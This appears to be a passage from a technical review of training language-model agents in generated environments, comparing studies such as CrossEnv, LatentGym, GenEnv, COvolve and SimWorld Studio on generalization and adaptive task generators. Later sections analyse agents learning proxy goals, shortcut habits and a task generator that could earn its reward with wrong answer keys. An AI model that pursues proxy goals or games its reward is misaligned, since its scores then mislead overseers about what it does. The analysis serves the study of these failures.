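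### A comparison at matched difficulty

To separate the effect of the source from that of difficulty, a team could compare tasks that are equally hard:

1. Choose reference models that have not trained on the pipeline's tasks, and let them attempt every task from both sources many times.
2. Group the tasks by the reference models' success rate, by subject and by the number of commands a solution needs. Keep only groups that contain tasks from both sources.
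3. Train the agent, and compare its gains on the two sources within each group, with the same limit on turns.

If the gains are still larger on the pipeline's tasks, measured difficulty does not explain the difference. The cause might be the wording of the instructions, the usual arrangement of the files or weak completion tests. If the untrained agent is the reference model, the team needs one set of attempts to group the tasks and another to measure the gain, for the same reason that Rutherford and colleagues replay the worst levels.

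TerminalBench 2.0 is too small and too hard to group by success rate with the models in the table. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved about two of the 89 tasks, so nearly all of them would fall into one group with a success rate near zero. A stronger reference model would spread the tasks across more groups. The team could also apply the pipeline's own rule to the outside tasks and keep only those that o3 solves at least once in 16 tries. A crossed test like the one in SimpleLogic would also control for difficulty, but it would require a second pipeline and agents trained on it.

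### New combinations of familiar services

Some newer studies change one thing at a time between training and test. In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) used language models to build simulated services, such as flight booking and restaurant reservation, and tasks that require several of them. For example, an agent may have to book a restaurant that suits a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location.

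The team then tested the agents on two groups of 150 tasks, each drawn from 30 pairs of services. In one group, the agents had used both services together in training. In the other, they knew each service but had never used the two together. A task counted as solved only if the agent met every requirement. The gains over the untrained models, in percentage points, were:

| Model size | Familiar pairs | New pairs |
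|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 4 billion | 30.0 | 24.0 |
| 8 billion | 28.0 | 16.0 |

Most of the gain carried over to new pairs, though less did for the largest model. For the two smaller models, the differences between familiar and new pairs could be due to chance, and one group may be harder because the two contain different tasks. Some partial scores differ more. On tasks that check the final state of the services, the smallest model gained 37.5 points with familiar pairs and none with new ones, but those figures cover only the tasks on which both the trained and untrained models had such a score.

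Even the new pairs are a same-generator test, because the same pipeline produced the services, the tasks and the checks. Yu and colleagues also used four outside benchmarks, where the 8-billion-parameter model gained between 0.8 and 9.2 points. These benchmarks differ from the training tasks in both difficulty and subject, so the drop from 28 to 16 to 9 or less does not measure distance from the generator. The team also sorted the outside tasks by how closely their instructions resembled a training instruction. On each benchmark, the agents improved on average even on the quarter of tasks with the least similar instructions, and gains did not consistently grow with similarity. This suggests that similar instructions were not the main source of the improvement.

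### One test and several kinds of training

Difficulty cannot explain a gap in scores between two agents that take the same test. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) allows such a comparison with text games that share a hidden rule. In one game, the agent must guess a number between 1 and 1,000 ten times in a row. The hidden rule might be that only 137 and 793 come up. A good agent notices this after a few rounds and starts guessing those two numbers.

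The team trained Qwen3-8B on sequences of ten rounds and rewarded it for its total score across them. On games whose hidden rules had appeared in training, the trained agents scored on average 99% higher than the untrained model. With new hidden rules in the same games, they scored 55% higher. In games left out of training, they scored 14% higher.

Part of the first drop comes from a difference in difficulty. In Word Ladder, a game about turning one word into another, the trained agent scored 9.20 with the familiar rules and 9.35 with a new rule. The untrained model scored 5.35 and 7.42, so the new rule was evidently easier. The agent's advantage therefore halved even though its own score rose slightly.

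The comparison for left-out games does not have this problem. The team trained one agent on four games, and others on three of the four, and tested them on the same games with the same hidden rules. The total rewards were:

| Test game | Untrained | Trained on the other three games | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 |
| Word Ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
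| Secretary | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 |

Agents trained without the test game improved 2% to 25% as much as agents trained with it. The agents had learned something general about looking for patterns across rounds, but most of the improvement depended on practising the test game itself.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found a similar pattern with five existing environments: an online shop, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. They trained a separate agent in each environment and tested it in all five. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were as follows, where the third column averages the four agents that had trained elsewhere:

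| Test environment | Untrained | Trained elsewhere | Trained there |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shop) | 28.6 | 32.5 | 86.5 |
| SearchQA (search) | 31.2 | 31.1 | 46.1 |
| TextCraft (crafting) | 33.6 | 37.8 | 80.9 |
| ALFWorld (household) | 26.6 | 25.1 | 92.0 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 67.0 | 77.6 | 88.8 |

The average gain was about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere. An agent trained in WebShop has learned how the shop's search box and product pages work, which was part of the purpose of the training, so most of the difference is not objectionable contamination. The high score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the agent can handle other websites.

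Training carried over much better to harder tasks in the same environment than to a new environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. That gain was larger than the one on the easier tasks, where the model had less room to improve. Task difficulty can therefore make a gain look larger or smaller, depending on the agent's score before training.

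The averages obscure both gains and losses from transfer. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on the list. Testing on new BabyAI levels would not have revealed this, because those levels also provide the list.

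The resemblance between two environments is a poor guide to how well training in one carries over to the other. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained agents in one of four environments and tested them in the other three. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid, improved performance in a simulated science laboratory more than training on household tasks did, although the household tasks resemble the laboratory ones more closely. The team links transfer to how much information the agent has to process at each step and how much planning a task requires. In preliminary experiments, scores rose in the training environment but fell in unfamiliar ones. Adding irrelevant details to the training observations improved results in unfamiliar environments.

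### Synthetic training that carried over

Training on generated environments can still improve agents' performance on outside benchmarks. Wang and colleagues' pipeline, Agent World Model, starts from the names of 100 popular websites and uses GPT-5 to create 1,000 simulated services, each with a database, tools and ten tasks. The team trained agents on 526 of these services and on nothing from the benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter agent improved on all three outside benchmarks: from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, from 26.4% to 33.5% on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and from 6.7% to 11.2% on MCP-Universe, which uses real online services.

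GPT-5 also judged success during training. Its errors might inflate scores on the pipeline's own tasks, but they could not have inflated these results in the same way, because the outside benchmarks have their own scoring. The number of environments mattered a great deal. A smaller model did much worse after training on only 10 services than before, probably because it had adapted to those few. Training on 100 services improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further.

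Yu and colleagues later got less favourable results when they ran the published Agent World Model agents on their four outside benchmarks, finding little or no gain over the untrained models. The 8-billion-parameter agent matched the untrained model on three benchmarks and scored lower on the fourth. One possible reason is a difference in set-up. Wang and colleagues had trained their agents to see only the most recent steps of a task. When they gave the 4-billion-parameter agent the full history instead, its τ²-bench score fell from 22.6% to 9.4%, below the untrained model's 15.8%. A low score on an outside benchmark can therefore reflect a mismatch between how the agent receives information in training and in testing, as well as a lack of general skill.

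*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues, 2026) reports strong transfer from a generator that uses no language model. The generator creates a world of 1,000 people with relatives, friends, jobs and hobbies, and writes an article about each person from a template. It then produces questions such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Alice?", with up to seven links in the chain. The agent has to find the answer by searching the articles.

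In a new world of the same size, the trained agents did as well as in the training world at every level of difficulty. The generator records the number of links in each question, so questions of equal difficulty could be compared. All four models also improved on all six outside benchmarks, where the questions are mostly about real people and places. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given answer and the correct one, rose from 25.5 to 48.4.

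Two of those benchmarks form a matched pair. SynthWorlds-RM asks about real people and things, and SynthWorlds-SM asks questions with the same structure about invented ones. A model that relies on remembered facts should do better on the real version. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 17.7 on the real version and 9.9 on the invented one. After training in the fictional worlds, it scored 34.6 and 34.2, nearly closing the gap. Training on the same number of questions about real facts widened the gap instead. For Phi-4-mini, however, training in the fictional worlds slightly widened the gap, from 7.0 to 8.4 points.

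Agents could also learn a bad habit from training on the same generator. When Kabra and colleagues added conditions to the questions, such as "whose hobby is reading", the agents learned to paste the whole question into the search box. The rare details brought up the right article, so the agents no longer needed to break the question into parts. This habit hurt their results on the outside benchmarks. It should work just as well in any new world from that generator, so agents that relied on it would still score well on a same-generator test.

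### Success rates and goals

Most of the TerminalBench failures that Gandhi and colleagues describe look like a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. The BabyAI agent's failure to choose valid actions in the online shop does too.

An agent trained on terminal tasks can still learn a proxy goal. Suppose its training tasks tell it to delete log files more than 30 days old, and every log in those tasks is that old. It could learn to delete old logs or to empty the folder. A task that distinguishes these goals would include a recent log, and its completion tests would have to check that the log was still there afterwards. TerminalBench 2.0 may contain such tasks for some proxies, but an agent that solves 3% of the benchmark would fail most of them whatever its goal.

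The new hidden rules in LatentGym come closer to a proxy-goal test. If an agent memorized a rule from training, such as always choosing the same option, a level where a different option is best would be a distinguishing level. But total reward does not show whether a low-scoring agent was following the old rule or failed to find the new one.

Agent World Model could have taught agents to always call a tool, because its training tasks never required a refusal and its reward penalized refusals. One category of BFCLv3 tests for this habit with requests that none of the available tools can fulfil, so the right response is not to call one. On that category, the 8-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 after training, and Wang and colleagues think the reward was probably responsible. The scores of the 4- and 14-billion-parameter agents barely changed. The decline is not visible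 in the 8-billion-parameter agent's overall BFCLv3 score, which rose by 12 points.

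## GenEnv, COvolve and SimWorld Studio: generators that evolve with the agent

The Endless Terminals pipeline produced its tasks before training began, so the agents' results could not affect them. Other recent systems use generators that adapt to the agent. In their survey, Li and colleagues call this adaptation "difficulty-driven evolution" when it is meant to match tasks to the agent's current ability.

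*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) trains a task-writing model to produce tasks that the agent solves about half the time. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra et al., 2026) uses one language model to write both policies and environments that defeat them. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent builds 3D scenes and makes navigation harder as the navigating agent improves. *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) lets the model in training choose the settings of its own puzzle generator.

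| System | Aim of the generator | What it receives about the agent | What changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEnv | Tasks solved about half the time | Success rates | The weights of both models |
| COvolve | Environments where the current policies do worst | The policies' code and their score | The collections of environments and policies |
| SimWorld Studio | Harder routes once the agent does well enough | Success rates | The difficulty setting and the agent's written rules |
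| From Trainee to Trainer | Settings that will help the next round of training | Failure counts by type and puzzle size | The generator's settings and the model's weights |

### GenEnv: aiming for half success

In GenEnv, the agent and the task-writing model, called the simulator, both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The simulator writes variations of existing training tasks and supplies the correct answer or a check for each. If the agent solves *k* tasks in a batch of *n*, its success rate is *p* = *k*/*n*, and the simulator's reward is

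R = exp[−β(*p* − 0.5)²],

where β controls how quickly the reward falls as *p* moves away from one half. The agent learns from its own successes by reinforcement learning. To update the simulator, the team fine-tunes it on tasks it has written, with weights proportional to e^R. Since R lies between 0 and 1, these weights differ by a factor of at most 2.7. A separate filter probably matters more, because it excludes every batch with a success rate outside 40 to 60% from the simulator's updates.

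Guo and colleagues justify the target of one half with a result about the training signal. Under certain assumptions, the expected squared size of the agent's update on a task is roughly proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) = 1/4 − (*p* − 1/2)²,

which is Rutherford and colleagues' learnability score and peaks at *p* = 1/2.

They also bound the chance that noisy success rates put two kinds of task in the wrong order. If the true rates are Δ₁ and Δ₂ away from one half, with Δ₁ the smaller, and the agent attempts each kind *n* times, that chance is at most

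4 exp[−(2/9)(Δ₂ − Δ₁)²*n*].

The bound requires about 219 attempts at each task to distinguish tasks the agent solves 50% of the time from tasks it solves 80% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of error. The bound is loose, but it provides no guarantee with only a handful of attempts.

The main experiment tested the agent on five existing benchmarks, not on tasks from the simulator:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B before training | After GenEnv |
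|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 14.2 | 54.5 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 7.0 | 41.8 |
| API-Bank (tool use) | 61.6 | 79.1 |
| Bamboogle (multi-step questions) | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| TravelPlanner (trip planning) | 14.3 | 16.6 |

These are large gains, but it is unclear how independent the tests were. The simulator's variations start from 544 training tasks, and the paper does not state where those tasks came from. If some came from the benchmarks' own training sets, the agent had practised on tasks very similar to the test tasks. The team also split ALFWorld tasks into single steps and scored each turn of a BFCL conversation separately, so these two scores measure how well the agent chooses its next action more than whether it can finish a task.

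The table does not show how much of the gain came from adapting the simulator, but Guo and colleagues also compared several kinds of training by their validation scores on BFCL. GenEnv scored 0.458, a 12.3% improvement over a version whose simulator kept writing new tasks but never learned from the agent's success rates. This is the best evidence that adaptation helped. An agent trained on tasks that the larger model Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance scored 0.438, even with 3.3 times as much data. That 0.02 difference is small, and the paper doesn't report how much scores varied across repeated runs.

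The simulator can also earn its full reward without matching difficulty to ability. If half of its answer keys are wrong, an agent that solves every task correctly will record a success rate of 50%. The team discards attempts that a check cannot process, but a check can run without errors and still contain the wrong answer. The gains on outside benchmarks suggest that most keys were good enough to learn from.

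### COvolve: environments written to defeat the agent

COvolve's policies are Python programs instead of neural networks. GPT-5.2 writes both the policies and the environments, and each environment is itself a small generator that lays out a new level for every episode. The experiments cover grid mazes with keys and locked doors, navigation around obstacles on a plane, and driving in the CARLA simulator. Each round has four steps:

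1. GPT-5.2 writes several variants of an existing policy, and the system keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
2. The system runs every policy so far in every environment so far and records the success rates, averaged over 100 episodes per pair.
3. It calculates the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case score across all the environments. An agent using this mixture picks one of the policies at random, with the calculated probabilities, at the start of each episode.
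4. GPT-5.2 receives the code of these policies, their probabilities and their score, and writes several variants of the latest environment. The system keeps the one where the mixture scores lowest.

This is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. If m_ij is the success rate of policy *i* in environment *j*, step 3 finds the probabilities p_i that achieve

max over p of min over *j* of Σ p_i m_ij.

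The following invented success rates show why it can help to keep an old policy:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Policy 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Policy 2 handles the newer environment but has become worse at the older one, where it scores 0.4. An agent that uses policy 1 a third of the time and policy 2 the rest scores 0.6 in both.

A search for low scores could end up with unsolvable levels, as in the corner maze, so COvolve uses hand-written functions to check that each level can be solved.

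Sygkounas and colleagues tested the policies on standard environments from outside the loop: three mazes and a CARLA town that had not appeared in training. They compared COvolve's mixture with the latest policy alone and with an equal mixture of all policies. The average scores over two runs were:

| Test | Latest policy | Equal mixture | COvolve's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom maze | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
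| DoorKey maze | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| LockedRoom maze | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| CARLA Town02 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

COvolve's mixture and its latest policy both solved every maze episode, so the mazes don't show which is better. The team describes these mazes as much simpler than the ones GPT-5.2 had written. The mixture did better by 0.09 in Town02, but this could be due to chance, since there were only two runs and the standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.09.

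The other main comparison used all the environments generated during the same run. The latest policy had become worse in some earlier environments, while the mixture still performed well. Part of this advantage is expected, because the system chose the mixture for its worst-case score on these same environments. The result shows that the mixture prevents forgetting, but it is weak evidence of generalization.

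Building up to difficult environments mattered. GPT-5.2 consistently failed when it tried to write a policy for the hardest environment in each domain without working through the easier ones. Standard reinforcement-learning agents scored 0% in the later mazes and in the hardest navigation environment they tried.

### SimWorld Studio: harder routes after success

SimWorld Studio's coding agent, SimCoder, builds scenes such as city blocks in Unreal Engine 5, a game engine. SimCoder can revise its scenes using success rates or full records of the agent's attempts. The published co-evolution experiment is much simpler, with eight fixed stages of difficulty. In the easiest, routes are 4 to 8 metres long and have no moving obstacles. In the hardest, routes are 25 to 35 metres long, moving obstacles fill 35% of the walkable area, and the agent may start facing away from its target.

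The agent is Qwen3.5-9B with a list of written rules, such as turning around first if the goal is behind it. In each round, the agent attempts 20 episodes, and a language model then adds rules based on the failures. SimCoder moves to the next stage when the agent's average success rate over the last five rounds reaches a threshold, which falls from 80% at the easiest stage to 45% at the hardest. Neither model's weights change.

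After 25 rounds, the agent succeeded in 90% of the 329 episodes of SimWorld-MMNav, a separate navigation benchmark. An agent that had practised only at the fourth stage scored 72%, and the untrained agent 50%. The 18-point advantage is too large to come from chance in the choice of test episodes, but it could partly reflect variation between training runs, since the paper does not report repeated runs. Practising at several stages might also help regardless of when the agent moves between them. The paper lists a third form of training, at randomly chosen stages, which could show whether the timing matters, but does not mention it when discussing the results.

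SimCoder did not make the benchmark's scenes, so this is an outside test, but it is not completely separate from training. The benchmark and the training environments both use Unreal Engine 5, and some of the benchmark's developers also built SimWorld, the software library that SimWorld Studio extends.

*SIMWORLD STUDIO* also reports an experiment without co-evolution in which the agent was tested on new maps from the same generator, SimCoder. Untrained Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.4% of target coordinates and none of the target objects. With a memory of its practice attempts, it reached 7.4% of the coordinates and 14.6% of the objects. The generator's own test was far harder than the outside benchmark, the opposite of the result for Endless Terminals. This may be partly because the agent could travel at most 10 metres (40 steps of 25 centimetres), while some routes were up to 20 metres long.

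### A model that sets its own training puzzles

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to plan collision-free routes for several robots on a grid with holes. Training had three rounds, each with 4,000 two-robot puzzles. The generator has three settings for each of eight grid sizes, from 3×3 to 10×10: the share of puzzles of that size, the share of squares that are holes, and the share of puzzles in which a robot must wait for another to pass. After each round, the model received its failure counts on a fixed validation set and wrote the settings for the next round.

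The final test used a separate, fixed set of puzzles with three to five robots, more than the model had seen in training. The percentages of puzzles with a valid solution were:

| How the training settings were chosen | 3 robots | 4 robots | 5 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| At random, then kept fixed | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| By the original, untrained model | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
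| By the model in training | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |

Practice with a fixed generator produced most of the improvement over no training. Letting the model change the generator's settings added 3.6 to 11.3 points, and the partly trained model chose better settings than the original model. Chen and colleagues suggest that training improves a model's ability to diagnose its own weaknesses.

The test was fixed in advance and included more robots, but it varied the same grid sizes, holes and waiting as the training generator. The team also used scores on this test to choose the model's final instructions from six candidates, so the published scores are probably a little too high. The instructions made a large difference to the scores. When they included full details of the training algorithm, the three-robot score was only 38.8%, below the score with fixed random settings.

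### How a proxy goal survives

The cup robot shows what these objectives do to a proxy goal. Suppose it has learned to visit the red table instead of fetching the cup. The generator can add obstacles and can also move the cup to a blue table. It aims for 50% success, and the success check is correct. With invented numbers, three rounds might go as follows:

| Round | Obstacles per new apartment | Success in new apartments | Success in a fixed set, red table | Success in a fixed set, blue table |
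|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 6 | 50% | 75% | 0% |

Every apartment in the fixed sets has four obstacles. The generator adds more as the robot gets better at avoiding them. With β = 10, GenEnv's formula gives a reward of 1 for apartments that the robot solves half the time but only 0.08 for those with a blue table, where it always fails. So the generator learns to keep the cup on the red table, and the robot retains its proxy goal. Selecting levels by learnability has the same weakness.

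There is an exception, because GenEnv calculates success over a whole batch. If half the apartments in a batch have blue tables and the rest are easy, the success rate is 50% and the generator gets its full reward. The robot would then practise with blue tables but would rarely earn a reward there.

The problem is worse if the success check only records whether the robot went to the red table and came back. Apartments with blue tables then also have a 50% success rate at the right number of obstacles, so the success rate doesn't steer the generator away from them. But in those apartments the robot is rewarded for coming back without the cup, which strengthens the proxy goal.

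A generator that looks for failures would choose the blue table in the first round, since 0% is lower than 50%, but only if it can write such an apartment and the check scores it correctly. COvolve's instructions to GPT-5.2 keep the task fixed, and in the driving domain every route follows the same loop through Town01. A policy that had memorized this loop instead of following its input route might fail more often with more traffic and reckless pedestrians, but those changes would never show which of the two it was following. The test in Town02 could show this, because the route there is different.

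COvolve has an advantage over systems that share only scores because it gives GPT-5.2 the policies' code. A line that steers the robot towards a particular table could reveal the proxy before the robot has failed. Other generators could read records of what the agent did. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a teacher model reads an agent's attempts before changing the agent's tools and automatic feedback. For example, it can detect that a coding agent runs fewer tests as training continues. A similar model might detect that a robot returned without the cup even when the check recorded a success, provided the model is given a description of what the robot was supposed to fetch.

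An agent pursuing some proxy goals could still pass SimWorld Studio's thresholds. It can advance from the easiest stage while failing every episode of one kind, if that kind makes up at most 20% of the total and the agent solves all the others. At the last threshold, the limit is 55%. The agent's new rules also come only from failed attempts, so an agent that succeeds for the wrong reason gets no correction.

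### Scores from a moving test

In the invented example, the robot scores 50% in new apartments in every round, although it is becoming much better at avoiding obstacles. Scores in GenEnv also levelled off. The agent's success rate on the simulator's tasks rose from 13.8% and then stayed mostly between 40 and 60%, as the simulator's reward was designed to ensure. A steady score could mean that the agent is improving as the tasks get harder, or that neither is changing. The agent's answers grew from 137 to 204 tokens by the sixth pass through training, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign of harder tasks. But an agent can also give longer answers to tasks of the same difficulty.

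A test that changes can also make an agent look better than it is. When the original, untrained Qwen3-4B chose the settings for the robot puzzles, it at first used only grids of 6×6 or smaller for training. The final model in Chen and colleagues' experiment solved 51.7% of three-robot puzzles across all eight sizes, but 62.2% across the four smallest. If the test had copied those early settings, with equal numbers of each size, the same model would have scored more than 10 points higher. The fixed validation and test sets prevented this.

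COvolve's table of policies and environments offers another solution. If the team in the invented two-by-two table had tested each policy only in the environment that was new at the time, the score would have dropped from 1.0 to 0.8, as if the agent had become worse. Testing both policies in environment 2 shows that the agent learned to do better there, improving from 0.2 to 0.8, while testing both in environment 1 shows that it forgot some of what it had learned earlier, dropping from 1.0 to 0.4. To make such comparisons, a team has to archive earlier environments and leave them unchanged.

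Keeping old policies also helps show whether the environments have become harder. The latest policy may do badly in a new environment because of a weakness that earlier policies did not have. A mixture of past policies is less affected by one policy's weakness. But COvolve recalculates its mixture every round, so comparing environments across rounds would require running the same set of policies in all of them.

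Each run creates its own archive, so archive scores from separate runs are not comparable. Sygkounas and colleagues therefore report their two runs separately instead of averaging the scores. They could have tested each run's final mixture on the other run's archive, just as the SimpleLogic experimenters tested each model on the other generator's puzzles. The policies would then have been tested on environments they had not trained on, although GPT-5.2 would have written both archives.

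An archive is also limited to the variation that the generator produced. If the cup robot's team froze apartments from all three rounds, the cup would be on a red table in every one, so testing on the archive could not expose the proxy goal.
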